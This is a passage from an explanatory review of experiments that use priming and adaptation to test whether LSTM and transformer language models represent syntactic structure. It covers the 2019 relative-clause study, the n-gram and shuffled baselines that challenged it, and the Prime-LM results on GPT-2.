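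This is a different sense of "hierarchical" from the one in "hierarchical syntax". A hierarchy of sentence types is a classification, like the one that puts cats and dogs under mammals. A parse tree represents the structure of a single sentence. It would show that "that the employee welcomed" belongs to the noun phrase headed by "conspiracy", so the subject of "divided" is "conspiracy", not "employee". A system can sort sentences into nested classes without working out the structure of each one.

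A program that records only which of the words "that", "by" and "and" each sentence contains could produce nearly the same hierarchy. Suppose the distance between two sentence types is the number of these words that occur in only one of them. On average, the five kinds of relative clause are 1.2 words apart from each other and 2 words from coordination. Among the object and passive relatives, types that match in one feature are 1 word apart, and types that match in neither are 2 apart. The program never groups words together, so nested similarity between sentence types cannot by itself show that a model builds phrases. Kodner and Gupta later obtained much of the pattern from language models that could not have used phrase structure either.

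### Models with no training

Prasad and colleagues tested the role of function words. They adapted untrained models to the same 20 sentences and computed D, the ratio of the adaptation effect on members of a class to the effect on non-members. The content words in the test sentences were new to these models, so any grouping must come from function words or from some other regularity of the templates that 20 sentences can teach, such as sentence length.

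Prasad and colleagues computed D for three classes: relative clauses of the same type, relative clauses that are alike in being reduced or unreduced, and relative clauses in general. The untrained models had a D above 1 for all three. This was unexpected for relative clauses in general, because no function word appears in all of them but never in coordination sentences. They suggest that the cue was "and", which appears in every coordination sentence and in none of the relative clause sentences.

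This is plausible because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 28,438 words gives each word a surprisal of about 15 bits. Adapting to 20 relative clauses quickly makes "the", "that" and "by" much more probable, but not "and". In a coordination sentence, the adapted model's surprisal is therefore lower on most of the function words but still very high on "and".

The trained models had a higher D than the untrained ones for relatives of the same type and for relatives that match in reduction. What they had learned from Wikipedia therefore strengthened these groupings beyond what function words alone could do. For relative clauses in general there was no difference. Prasad and colleagues concluded that this grouping came purely from the presence or absence of particular words, which takes back their earlier reading that the models track gaps. Their final position is that LSTMs may track an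 abstract property of a class of sentences only if the class also shares something visible. (The reduction class fits this description only loosely, since the two reduced types share little except "the" and the lack of "that".)

The control removes the evidence for a gap class, but it does not show that the models lack one, because an equal D can have different causes. An untrained model has to learn word frequencies from scratch, whereas a trained model has much less left to learn about how common "and" is. The trained models could therefore have relied partly on the gap and partly on "and" and still produced a similar ratio.

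Later work on LSTMs is divided. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel, who describe the abstractions found in 2019 as "still tied to surface cues", tested five models from the same collection, trained on more text (80 million words). Grammatical sentences with gaps and ungrammatical ones, such as "What did Sam eat and broccoli?", primed each other more than shuffled sentences did. They concluded that the models have a general representation of the existence of a gap, although the models showed no sign of learning the rules about where gaps can occur. However, most of their example sentences start with a question word followed by a verb like "did", and shuffling destroys that sequence too, so a surface cue could again partly explain the priming.

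Howitt and colleagues retrained an LSTM with 864 extra sentences modelled on "It is these snacks that Mary bought" and found no clear improvement on basic sentences with other kinds of gap. But the model already handled all but one of the constructions they tested, so there was little room for improvement. The exception was topicalisation, as in "These snacks, Mary bought today". Even when they trained the model directly on topicalised sentences, it learned to predict a gap after a fronted noun but not to treat a filled gap as unlikely. It is therefore not surprising that training on the "It is these snacks" sentences did not help with topicalisation.

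The evidence for a shared treatment of gaps is clearer in transformers. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) changed the internal states of transformers as they processed sentences. A gap signal learned from one construction often made the models predict a gap in another. Relative clauses were among the constructions that shared least with the rest.

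### More training text weakened the grouping

D fell as the training text grew from 2 to 20 million words, so the models trained on the least text had the clearest groupings. For a network of average size, the regression coefficients imply that D fell by about 0.06 for relative clauses of the same type and by about 0.03 for relative clauses in general. D fell mainly in the large networks, by an estimated 0.23 and 0.08 respectively with 1,600 units per layer, and hardly changed with 100 units.

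Prasad and colleagues inferred that more training reduces a model's ability to track abstract properties of sentences. If so, more text of the same kind would be unlikely to help. They suggested building syntactic biases into the network, training it on additional tasks, or adding selected sentences to its training data.

But D also falls when more of the adaptation effect comes from general familiarity with the templates. That may happen in a model that already predicts relative clauses well and learns little from 20 more, even though its grammar is as good as before or better.

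The agreement results of van Schijndel and colleagues favour this explanation. They measured how often the same models preferred a verb that agreed with its subject, and used Bayes factors to compare models trained on different amounts of text. A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if two groups differ than if they do not. Accuracy rose between 2 and 10 million words, with a Bayes factor of over 5,000 for a difference. Between 10 and 20 million words the Bayes factor was 0.1, which favours no change. The models therefore got better at agreement or stayed the same over the range in which D fell, so the fall probably does not reflect a general loss of syntax.

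A more recent study also found that sharing between constructions grows with training. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used interventions like those of Boguraev and colleagues on a small transformer at successive stages of its training on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They measured how strongly a gap signal learned from questions ("What did the doctor do?") changed the model's predictions in other questions and in topicalised sentences, and did the same with a signal learned from topicalised sentences. The effects within one construction were weak at about 10 million words and became strong only after about 50 million. The effects between the two constructions also grew, but they were smaller and did not reach the level Desai and Nair count as strong even at 100 million words.

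By this measure, all the models in the 2019 experiment had therefore stopped at an early stage. The 2026 result makes it hard to treat the fall in D as a general law about training data. It does not prove that LSTMs would have followed the same course with more text, because the two studies differ in network, constructions and method.

### Grouping did not predict agreement

Finally, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the grouping of relative clauses affects anything else a model does. They used test sentences from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which contains about 350,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. One pair is "The farmer that the parents love swims" and the same sentence with "swim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

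To do this reliably, the model has to connect "swims" with "farmer" and ignore the closer plural noun, "parents". Preferring the more frequent verb form does not help, because the set includes every combination of singular and plural nouns. Agreement across a relative clause therefore depends on the structure within one sentence, so it tests hierarchical syntax more directly than similarity between sentence types does. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was close to chance on object relatives like this one and slightly better on subject relatives such as "The farmer that loves the parents swims".

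Object relatives are rare in ordinary text, so a model is trained on few examples of agreement across them. But if it treated them as part of a larger class of relative clauses, it could apply what it had learned from the more common types. Prasad and colleagues therefore predicted that models with a higher D for object relatives would be more accurate on agreement across them.

They found no such relationship across the 75 models. In a regression that also included layer size and the amount of training text, the coefficient of D was −0.007 (standard error 0.098) for unreduced object relatives and −0.084 (standard error 0.113) for reduced ones. Results for other constructions in the set were similar. Networks with more units, however, were more accurate.

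The estimate for unreduced relatives is precise enough to rule out a large benefit from small differences in grouping. A model whose D was 0.1 higher than another's would be at most about two percentage points more accurate. The estimate does not show what a much stronger grouping would do. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the similarity between object relatives and the others may have been too weak to be useful, or that the models may not use it when they predict a verb. To test this, they propose studying models with a built-in bias towards treating all relative clauses alike.

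Either explanation limits what priming can show. The adaptation effect measures which sentence types a model would learn together with more training, while agreement accuracy measures how it already chooses verbs. The agreement results also suggest that the models rely on visible words. Van Schijndel and colleagues found that accuracy on object relatives with "that" rose to about 80% in larger networks, but without "that" it levelled off at around 70%, whatever the size of the network.

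A similar mismatch appears in more recent models when researchers look for syntax by a different method. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a sentence's parse tree from the internal states of 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They also measured how often each transformer preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs like Marvin and Linzen's. A probe's accuracy at recovering the trees did not predict the model's overall accuracy on the pairs, or its accuracy on agreement or on gaps. For some of the hardest pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. Whether the probe found the link matched whether the model chose the right sentence in only 40 to 60% of cases.

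## Can a model without syntax pass the same test?

Kodner and Gupta showed in 2020 that a model that only counts short word sequences reproduces part of the pattern that Prasad and colleagues found in 2019. The LSTMs from the 2019 study reproduce more of it than the counting model does, even after adapting to sentences whose words are in random order. By syntax, Kodner and Gupta mean nested phrase structure, not facts about word order. They argue that a test can reveal syntax only if a model without it fails. If such a model passes, they write, "there is no conclusion to be drawn".

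They suspected two surface cues. One is word pairs, such as the "that the" of unreduced object relatives. The other is similarity between words. Keeping the sentences plausible limits which nouns and verbs can combine, so the words in a template will be of similar kinds and probably occur in similar contexts in Wikipedia too. A model could then improve on the test sentences because their words resemble those of the adaptation sentences, even though no noun or verb recurs. The control in the 2019 study could not detect this effect because it used untrained networks, which have learned nothing about which words are alike.

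### A model that counts word sequences

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word by counting how often it has followed the words just before it. For a pair of words, and leaving refinements aside,

P(the | that) = count("that the") / count("that")

Kodner and Gupta's model uses sequences of up to four words, so it predicts each word from at most the three before it. When a long sequence is missing from the counts, the model uses shorter ones. In "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", it can use only "the employee welcomed" to predict "divided". It cannot link "divided" to "conspiracy", and it cannot group words into phrases.

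A model that only counts word sequences adapts to new sentences by adding them to its counts. Suppose "that" occurs 1,000 times in the original text and "the" follows it 200 times, a probability of 0.2. Twenty more sentences with "that the" raise this to 220/1,020, or about 0.216, and the surprisal of "the" falls by 0.11 bits. If the original text were ten times longer, the same 20 sentences would lower the surprisal by only 0.01 bits. Unlike an LSTM, the count model gives recent sentences no extra weight, so Kodner and Gupta trained 20 small models on separate portions of WikiText-2, a much smaller corpus than the one used to train the LSTMs.

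They then used the 2019 adaptation and test sentences unchanged. Because the test sentences have new nouns and verbs, a count for "the employee welcomed" does not help predict them. Only pairs like "that the" or "by the", or the overall frequency of a function word, can carry over.

This was enough for six of the seven sentence types. After adapting to one of these six, the n-gram models improved more on new sentences of that type than on the others, though the difference was not significant for the coordination matched to object and passive relatives. The result was reversed for unreduced passive relatives, which is odd, since these sentences contain more fixed pairs ("that was", "by the") than any other type. Kodner and Gupta do not explain the reversal.

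The n-gram models also showed traces of the finer grouping among object and passive relatives. The average adaptation effect was 0.610 when adaptation and test sentences matched in both passivity and reduction, 0.594 when they matched only in passivity, 0.575 when they matched only in reduction, and 0.572 when they matched in neither. The LSTMs produced the same ranking, but the differences between the n-gram averages are very small. Matching in reduction alone adds 0.003 bits per word over matching in neither, which makes a ten-word sentence about 2% more probable.

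The n-gram models did not group relative clauses into one broad class. Adapting them to one type of coordination improved their predictions for the other type more than for relative clauses, but adapting them to one kind of relative clause did not improve their predictions for other kinds significantly more than for coordination. This is unsurprising because no function word occurs in all five kinds of relative clause, and n-gram models count only visible words, not gaps.

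### The same LSTMs after shuffled sentences

For the other baseline, Kodner and Gupta used the trained LSTMs from the 2019 study and shuffled the words of every adaptation sentence. The sentence about the conspiracy might become "employee the divided that country welcomed the conspiracy the". They left the test sentences intact. They shuffled each adaptation sentence separately, so an order that happened to be grammatical would have little effect on the average.

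The same-type advantage again appeared for six of the seven types, all except the coordination matched to subject relatives. The largest relative advantage was for unreduced passive relatives, the one type for which the n-gram models had shown an effect in the wrong direction. Shuffled relative clauses helped other relative clauses much more than they helped coordination. But shuffled coordination sentences helped relative clauses more than they helped the other type of coordination, the reverse of the 2019 result.

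The cells were 0.65 for a match in both passivity and reduction, 0.53 for a match in only one, and 0.43 for a match in neither. To compare the three experiments, the table shows each of the other cells minus the "neither" cell, in bits per word.

| Adaptation and test sentences match in | LSTMs, intact sentences | LSTMs, shuffled sentences | n-gram models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
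| Reduction only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.038 |

About 70% of the gain from matching both features remained after the words were shuffled. But this gain was barely larger than the two separate gains combined (0.22 against 0.20), while for intact sentences the difference was greater (0.31 against 0.23). What distinguishes each specific type is therefore probably word order, which could mean phrase structure or just the word pair "that the".

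Kodner and Gupta suggest that a shuffled sentence can teach a model about its type because its vocabulary is plausible. But all seven templates use the same nouns and verbs, apart from some main verbs, so familiar kinds of words should help with the different-type test sentences about as much as with the same-type ones. Kodner and Gupta also assume that all the materials are plausible, but one type of coordination is often nonsensical.

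Function words are a better explanation, since "that", "was", "by" and "and" all survive shuffling. Unreduced passive relatives contain three of them, more than any other type, and showed the largest relative advantage. Reduced object relatives contain none, but a model can also learn from the absence of function words or from sentence length, which shuffling doesn't change. None of this explains why the advantage reversed for coordination. Shuffling removes the clearest mark of coordination, the position of "and" between a noun and a verb, but that should erase the advantage, not reverse it.

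### How much the baselines prove

The core of the objection is sound. Prasad and colleagues relied on statistical significance to validate their measure, but the n-gram models also produced significant effects on the same materials, so significance cannot validate it.

Kodner and Gupta go further and say that Prasad and colleagues could have reported the baseline results and drawn the same conclusions. That is an exaggeration, because neither baseline reproduced the whole pattern. The n-gram results showed no class of relative clauses, and one type contradicted the method. In the shuffled results, the two kinds of coordination, which have the same structure, looked less like each other than coordination looked like relative clauses.

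Kodner and Gupta argue that each baseline succeeds where the other fails. They suggest that word order and similar vocabulary together produce the larger effects in the LSTMs. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it, because neither experiment gave a model without syntax full use of both cues. An n-gram model captures some word order, but it treats "conspiracy" and "proposal" as unrelated words.

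The shuffled experiment is limited in a different way, because its LSTMs had learned from ordinary Wikipedia articles and only the 20 adaptation sentences were scrambled. The abstract's description of the baseline as an LSTM "trained on scrambled inputs" could suggest that it learned English from disordered text. Shuffling removed the syntax from the adaptation sentences but left intact whatever syntax the models had already learned. After a few extra instances of "was" and "by", a trained model may assign these words higher probability in the positions where it has learned that they belong, and those positions may depend on grammar. A network trained on shuffled text from the beginning would have been a cleaner example of a model without syntax.

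The experiment is still a good control on the adaptation sentences. The LSTMs' same-type advantage appears even without any structure in those sentences, so structure alone cannot explain the advantage after intact sentences. Sinclair and colleagues later cited the experiment among studies showing that language models are often insensitive to changes in word order. That reading is too strong, because shuffling removed nearly a third of the LSTMs' gain from matching both features and reversed the result for coordination.

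The closest thing to a published reply came in November 2020 from Bhattacharya and van Schijndel. Van Schijndel had also co-written the 2019 study. They argued that the effects are much larger in syntactic models, which is true when the comparison is with the n-gram baseline. In the n-gram model, a ten-word sentence is about 1.3 times as probable when both features match as when neither does, compared with nearly nine times in the LSTMs. The factor for the shuffled LSTMs is 4.6, so the difference there is much smaller. The size of the effect is also an uncertain guide to whether a model has syntax, because an LSTM can use more surface cues than an n-gram model can, and over longer distances.

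Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's own experiments show how a surface cue can be mistaken for a rule. People find "Which book did Will ask why John read?" more acceptable than "What did Will ask why John read?", probably because "which book" refers to a set of books already supplied by the context. Adapting LSTMs to questions with "which" phrases helped them with other such questions more than adapting them to unrelated sentences with gaps did. The models might have learned this principle, but they might also have relied on the word "which", since all these questions begin with it. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel therefore tested whether the models assigned lower surprisal to the "which" versions, in line with people's preference. The models assigned them higher surprisal, so Bhattacharya and van Schijndel concluded that the models had not learned the principle.

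None of these findings shows that LSTMs lack syntax. Kodner and Gupta consider it unlikely that LSTMs learn phrase structure, but they base this on other studies. A test that cannot distinguish models with syntax from models without it is not evidence for either side. Kodner and Gupta's rule that no conclusion follows when a non-syntactic model passes is slightly too strict. If syntactic models produce a pattern more fully than the best non-syntactic model, the pattern is some evidence of syntax, and its strength depends on how good the non-syntactic model is.

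### What the same-type comparison can separate

Two sentences of the same type can share several things besides their phrase structure. Comparing same-type test sentences with word-matched sentences of a different type rules out only some of these other similarities.

| Shared property | Does the comparison exclude it? | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The same nouns and verbs | Yes, because the test sentences use new ones | Part of the design |
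| Similar kinds of nouns and verbs | Mostly, because all types use the same words | Nonsense sentences |
| Function words | No | Shuffled adaptation sentences, or different function words in the two sets |
| Word pairs and short sequences | No | n-gram models |
| Order of word classes | No | Sentences with the same word classes but different phrases |

If an effect survives all these controls, phrase structure is the remaining explanation. Kodner and Gupta supplied two of the controls, but neither deals with the order of word classes. Their n-gram models count particular words, so they cannot learn that a noun tends to come before a verb, and their other control, shuffling, destroys all order. In the 2019 materials, each type has its own typical order of word classes. For example, an object relative is the only type in which the verb of the relative clause comes directly before the main verb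 ("welcomed divided"), unless an adverb separates them. A model that counted sequences of word classes could detect these patterns without building phrases. It would probably do better than the word-based n-gram models, so it is the most important missing baseline.

Psycholinguists had met the same problem earlier. The 2006 model by Franklin Chang and colleagues accounts for many findings on human priming, but Reitter and Keller (2007) point out in *Against Sequence Priming* that it does so with sequences of word classes and without any rules for building phrases. To find out whether people also repeat mere sequences, they searched 426 transcribed telephone conversations for repeated pairs of word classes. They distinguished pairs that can belong directly to one phrase, such as determiner and noun in "the girl", from pairs that never do. In "shows the girl his gun", the noun "girl" and the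 possessive "his" are adjacent but belong to different phrases. Of the 378 kinds of pair in their data, 80 always crossed a phrase boundary in this way.

Short-term priming fades within seconds, so Reitter and Keller tested whether a pair of word classes was more likely to recur soon after its first use than later. They excluded repetitions of the same words. For pairs within a phrase, the chance of repetition fell with the logarithm of the elapsed time (slope −0.067). For pairs that crossed a phrase boundary, the slope was 0.183 higher and therefore positive, so they showed no priming. This is some of the better evidence that people's short-term priming depends on phrases and not just on the order of word classes.

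Over a whole conversation, however, Reitter and Keller found priming for both kinds of pair. Nielsen and Christiansen cite this as a reason to doubt that priming depends on phrases, and add that pairs may be too short to capture a structure. The long-term result matters more for adaptation, because a model that changes its weights over 20 sentences is more like a speaker who gradually adjusts to a conversation than one who repeats the last sentence. If that analogy holds, adaptation corresponds to the kind of human priming that does not distinguish phrases from sequences.

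A sharper control for relative clauses is possible in English, similar to Bock and Loebell's contrast between "to Stella" and "to study". "The rumour that the employee resigned divided the country" has the same order of word classes as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", and both contain "that the". But "resigned" needs no object, so the clause about the rumour has no gap and is not a relative clause. If adapting to object relatives helped a model predict new object relatives more than sentences like the rumour one, function words and the order of word classes could not easily explain the difference. The 2019 materials contain no such sentences. It is also useful to test the opposite case, two sentences with the same main phrases but different words inside them, as later tests with transformers do.

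### Kodner and Gupta's proposals

Kodner and Gupta ask for a measure of success that non-syntactic baselines fail, and for materials with fewer surface cues. They suggest nonsense sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Such sentences would make it harder for a model to rely on words that usually occur together. But they would still contain "that the" and other function words, which are probably the larger problem in the relative-clause materials.

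Another option is to allow no shared words between the original training text, the adaptation sentences and the test sentences. Kodner and Gupta reject this, since a model that had never been trained on the test words would have nothing to generalise from. Even banning only shared function words between the adaptation and test sentences would rule out many constructions, such as English passives that name the agent, which need "by". Relative clauses allow some variation, since a model could be adapted to clauses with "which" and then tested on clauses with "that". Shared words are easier to avoid with datives, and later experiments on transformers used dative sentences that share no words.

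A numerical threshold also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), three language models wrote completions after an unrelated dative sentence. All three produced more prepositional datives after a prepositional prime than with no preceding sentence. When the baseline was a non-dative sentence, the increase was smaller and no longer significant after statistical correction. For double object datives, the increase over no preceding sentence was slight and not significant. A baseline with no preceding sentence can't separate the effect of the prime's structure from other effects a preceding sentence might have, such as setting a topic or a style.

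*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) describes a similar control for conversations. The researchers compared the grammatical rules in each model reply with those in the human turn it answered and with those in a human turn from a different conversation. Any overlap with the unrelated turn is due to chance or to the model's general habits, so only the additional overlap with the turn the model answered can count as reuse.

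Kodner and Gupta's most radical proposal is to stop inferring syntax from models' responses to template sentences. They would instead test models on natural text, in tasks such as question answering, using sentences that a system should be able to interpret only if it has grasped their structure. They argue that a model that solves such problems may as well have learned syntax, for practical purposes. This approach avoids the artificial regularity of templates, but, as they acknowledge, question-answering data have their own shortcuts, so these tests would need baselines too. The tests would also measure what a model can do with sentences rather than how it organises them, and the 2019 agreement test suggests that the two do not always go together.

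## Do transformers show priming from context when no words are shared?

Most transformers tested show some priming when the prime and the target share no words, but the effect is often lopsided and the evidence that it depends on phrase structure is weak. Kodner and Gupta had objected that the adaptation and test sentences used in 2019 shared function words. Sinclair and colleagues avoided nearly all such overlap by using datives, actives and passives. They also primed through context, so the model read the prime just before the target and its weights did not change.

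### Two primes for one target

Sinclair and colleagues give the model a prime, a full stop and a target, and add up the log probabilities of the words in the target. They do this once with a prime of the target's own structure (X) and once with a prime that describes the same event in the alternative structure (Y). The Priming Effect (PE) is the difference:

PE(X) = log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y)

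For the double object (DO) target "The guest threw the lady the pot", prime X could be "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" and prime Y "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". A positive PE means the matching prime made the target more probable. They pair each target with ten different primes and average the results.

This avoids the regression correction that Prasad and colleagues needed. The same target appears in both terms of the PE, so its starting probability cancels:

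PE(X) = [log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X)] − [log P(target X | prime Y) − log P(target X)]

Comparing the two primes requires no assumption about how the drop in surprisal grows with initial surprisal. The primes also contain the same nouns and verbs, so any general benefit from their vocabulary should mostly cancel too.

The cost is that the two primes may now differ in a way that has nothing to do with matching. One structure may simply make any following sentence more probable. In this example with invented numbers, the figures are log probabilities in bits:

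| Target | After a DO prime | After a PO prime | PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO | −58 | −60 | 2 |
| PO | −60.5 | −61 | −0.5 |

The DO prime helps both targets but helps the DO target more. One way to describe this is that matching adds 0.75 bits to each PE, while the general advantage of DO primes adds 1.25 bits to the PE for DO and subtracts 1.25 bits from the PE for PO.

Sinclair and colleagues call priming symmetrical if the PE is positive for both structures in a pair, asymmetrical if it is positive for one and close to zero for the other, and biased if it is positive for one and negative for the other, as in the table. They count symmetrical priming as evidence of structural priming and asymmetrical priming as partial evidence. They do not count biased priming, just as a model that always prefers plural verbs would not count as having learned agreement.

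This criterion is stricter than the one in most human experiments, which require only a positive log odds ratio. The equivalent ratio for a model is the sum of the two PEs, because the general advantage of one prime cancels in the sum. Here the sum is 1.5 bits. A model choosing between the two targets would pick the DO about 85% of the time after a DO prime and 67% after a PO prime, which psychologists would call ordinary priming. Biased priming is therefore compatible with some sensitivity to matching structure, but it is harder to tell apart from a general preference.

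Sinclair and colleagues note that the PE approaches the log odds ratio in Mahowald and colleagues' meta-analysis when probabilities are very small. They conclude that the two are directly comparable, but the underlying probabilities are of different kinds. The human probability is the share of descriptions that use a structure, whereas the model's is the probability of one exact sentence, which averages about 10⁻¹⁸ in Sinclair and colleagues' materials.

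### What Prime-LM removes and what it leaves

Sinclair and colleagues built Prime-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million pairs of prime and target sentences. It covers the dative alternation and the alternation between actives ("The nurse purchased the beer") and passives ("The beer was purchased by the nurse"). They generated the sentences from templates with 119 nouns, 48 transitive verbs and 16 verbs that allow both datives. Three native speakers checked a sample for each verb. Each version has 15,000 pairs per target structure, with ten primes for each of 1,500 targets.

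The vocabulary comes from a list of free associations, in which people named the first word that another word brought to mind. The list made it possible to exclude related words as well as identical ones. In the core set, no noun or verb occurs in both prime and target, and none in the prime is associated with one in the target. If the prime uses "a" or "an", the target uses "the", and vice versa. If a PO prime has "for", its target has "to". A typical pair is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "The professor sent the tea to the band", which share no words.

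Passives cannot meet this standard because English marks the agent of a passive only with "by", whereas datives allow a choice of prepositions. Leaving out the agent would remove "by", but then the active and passive versions would no longer report the same event. The core set therefore keeps "by" in both passive sentences and varies the auxiliary, using "was" in one and "is" in the other. The datives are the cleaner test, since Ziegler and colleagues found that human passive priming disappeared when the prime lost "by" and its auxiliary.

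The word-counting models of Kodner and Gupta could not show priming for both the PO and DO structures on the core datives. A model that predicts each word from the previous three uses the end of the prime only for the first words of the target, and the PO and DO versions of a target begin identically ("The guest threw the"). Any effect of the prime on those words would raise one PE and lower the other by the same amount.

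Primes and targets that share no words can still be similar in other ways. Every PO prime has the same order of word classes as its PO target, and in both the thing transferred comes before the person who receives it. A trained model may also treat "for" and "to" as similar words. Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge the first two similarities, which is why they prefer the term "structural" to "syntactic" priming. Success on the core set would show that a model has learned patterns more general than particular words, but those patterns could still be flat sequences.

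### Results on the core set

They tested eleven transformers that predict each next word from the words before it. Five belong to the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI released in 2019. Three are DialoGPT models, which are versions of GPT-2 further trained on dialogue, and three are GPT-Neo models, which follow the design of GPT-3. The largest GPT-Neo model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

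Most models had a positive PE for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed symmetrical priming for both alternations. The smaller GPT-2 models showed symmetrical priming for actives and passives, but among datives they showed priming only for the DO. The smallest DialoGPT was biased, since a passive prime raised the probability of an active target more than an active prime did.

Larger models did not consistently do better. Among the GPT-2 models, greater size made the results for the two dative structures more even, and among the DialoGPT models it removed the bias towards passives. But larger DialoGPT models also developed a bias towards DO datives. Each model's different sizes were trained on the same text, so size alone can change the pattern, but not always in the same direction.

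Sinclair and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The table shows how often a target was more probable after the matching prime than after the alternative.

| Target | Words shared with the matching prime | Matching prime won |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | 60.5% |
| Passive | "by" | 81.0% |
| PO | none | 65.4% |
| DO | none | 72.1% |

If the model had only a general preference for one kind of prime, the two figures in each alternation would add up to roughly 100%, because the preference would raise one figure and lower the other by about the same amount. They add up to 141.5% for actives and passives and 137.5% for datives, so matching clearly has some influence. The highest figure belongs to the one structure with a shared word, and the 60.5% for actives is a modest margin. The datives are therefore the best evidence here, although the effect is absent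 in about three cases out of ten.

Sinclair and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on three masked language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. To score a target, they hid each of its words in turn and added up the log probabilities. All three models showed biased priming. This may be because a model that sees the rest of the target relies less on the prime, but these models also differ from GPT-2 in training text, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

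### Why two LSTMs showed nothing

Sinclair and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried two existing LSTMs and found no notable PE. This does not necessarily contradict the 2019 study, because both LSTMs were trained on text whose sentences were in random order. The words within each sentence were in their normal order, unlike in Kodner and Gupta's shuffled experiment. In ordinary text, neighbouring sentences tend to repeat structures, so a model can learn to use the last sentence to predict the next. In randomly ordered text, the last sentence doesn't help with prediction, so training does not reward a model for using it. Sinclair and colleagues knew of no available LSTM trained on text in its original order.

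The null result therefore concerns what these models carry from one sentence to the next and leaves open how they represent structure within a sentence. It is also compatible with priming by weight update, which does not require the model to keep the prime in context.

In *Cross-language structural priming in recurrent neural network language models*, Frank (2021) offers a comparison with LSTMs. He trained five of them on nearly 17 million Dutch and English sentences, with the two languages randomly mixed. He then adapted them to single sentences like "The wizard guards the king and the princess protects the prince", with or without a comma before "and". Without the comma, a reader may first read "the king and the princess" as a unit and then stumble at "protects". The models' extra surprisal at "protects" was larger after a prime with the comma than after one without it, as structural priming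 predicts. The comma is a surface cue, so this result is poor evidence for abstract syntax. But it does show that LSTMs trained on randomly mixed languages can respond to a prime when their weights change.

The comparison also shows how much the two methods differ. Priming by context works only if a model has learned to use earlier sentences, and a model could have excellent grammar without learning to do this.

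### Similar words, repeated words and nonsense

The remaining experiments change one feature of the core set at a time and use only GPT-2 Large. In the first, Sinclair and colleagues made the verbs similar, as in "The chief struck the mayor" and "A bishop was beaten by a hero", or all the nouns, or all the content words. They chose words that people associate with each other and that have similar numerical representations in a separate word-embedding model.

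Similar words increased the priming effect, though less for prepositional-object targets than for the others. A similar verb alone increased it about as much as similar nouns did, and making both the verb and the nouns similar added little except for double-object targets. This last condition left only 228 pairs of actives and passives and 1,648 of datives, instead of the usual 15,000 per structure.

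Both primes in a PE contain the same content words, so a simple tendency to expect words related to the prime should raise both terms equally. The increase must come from how the words combine with their positions. The model may match structures more strongly when their words are alike, or it may expect a similar kind of word at a similar point in the sentence. Sinclair and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish stronger structural matching from an independent influence of the words.

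Repeating words had a larger effect. The prime and target shared one noun, all the nouns, the verb, or all the function words, and each shared word kept the same role in the event. Repeating the verb increased the priming effect more than repeating all the nouns, which resembles the lexical boost in people. But for active and double-object targets, repeating the function words increased it most.

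That is a warning sign, because Bock's 1989 experiment found that in people, "for" datives primed "to" datives as well as other "to" datives did. One likely explanation is that the models are sensitive to which words are adjacent. When the determiners match, a DO prime such as "The teacher cooked the worker the chicken" has "the" directly after a noun, as does the target "The guest threw the lady the pot". The PO version of the prime has "for" in that position. An active sentence has "the" directly after its main verb, while a passive one has "by". A model could pick up either pattern from the prime and reuse it without grouping any words into phrases. Once function words recur, the PE therefore measures both structure and surface cues, which is the best argument for relying on the core set.

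To see how large the PE could get, Sinclair and colleagues also used the target itself as the prime. The PE was then 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for POs and 10.1 for DOs, and none of the conditions with repeated words came close to these ceilings. The ceiling is about four times higher for DOs than for actives, so the same PE is a much larger share of the possible effect for an active. PEs for the four structures are therefore not on the same scale, even though the measure cancels the target's starting probability.

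In the next experiment they made the primes nonsensical by choosing nouns that do not suit the verb, as in "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", but kept the targets sensible. If the model represents structure separately from meaning, such a prime should work nearly as well as a normal one. Iva Ivanova and colleagues had found that people show about as much priming from anomalous sentences as from normal ones.

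In GPT-2 Large, however, the PE became negative for active and PO targets and shrank but stayed positive for passive and DO targets. Sinclair and colleagues call this result asymmetrical, although a negative PE makes it biased by their own definition. They conclude that the model's use of structure is not independent of plausibility.

The order of people and things may explain part of the result. In a sensible PO dative, a thing usually comes before a person ("threw the pot to the lady"), and in a DO the person comes first. Randomly chosen nouns remove this regularity. If GPT-2 Large had relied on it in the core set, nonsense primes would leave little except a general preference for sentences that follow a passive or a DO. The results fit this pattern, but the explanation was not tested, and nonsensical sentences may also disrupt the model's predictions in other ways. A follow-up could use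 nonsense primes that keep people and things in their usual positions.

### Distance and number of primes

To test whether priming fades, they put the prime in one of four positions in a four-sentence context and filled the other three with short sentences that had no object, such as "you might come" and "he did remain". *Probing by Priming* (Jumelet, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account of the study, gives the example of "A king kills a mayor" followed by three fillers and then the target, "The nurse forgot the chicken".

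The PE was largest when the prime came directly before the target. With three sentences between them, it fell sharply for datives but stayed fairly high for actives and passives. The quick decline resembles the decay of short-term activation in people. However, Bock and Griffin found human priming across ten intervening sentences, so dative priming in GPT-2 Large seems to lack the longer-lasting component. That would not be surprising, since the model's weights stay the same.

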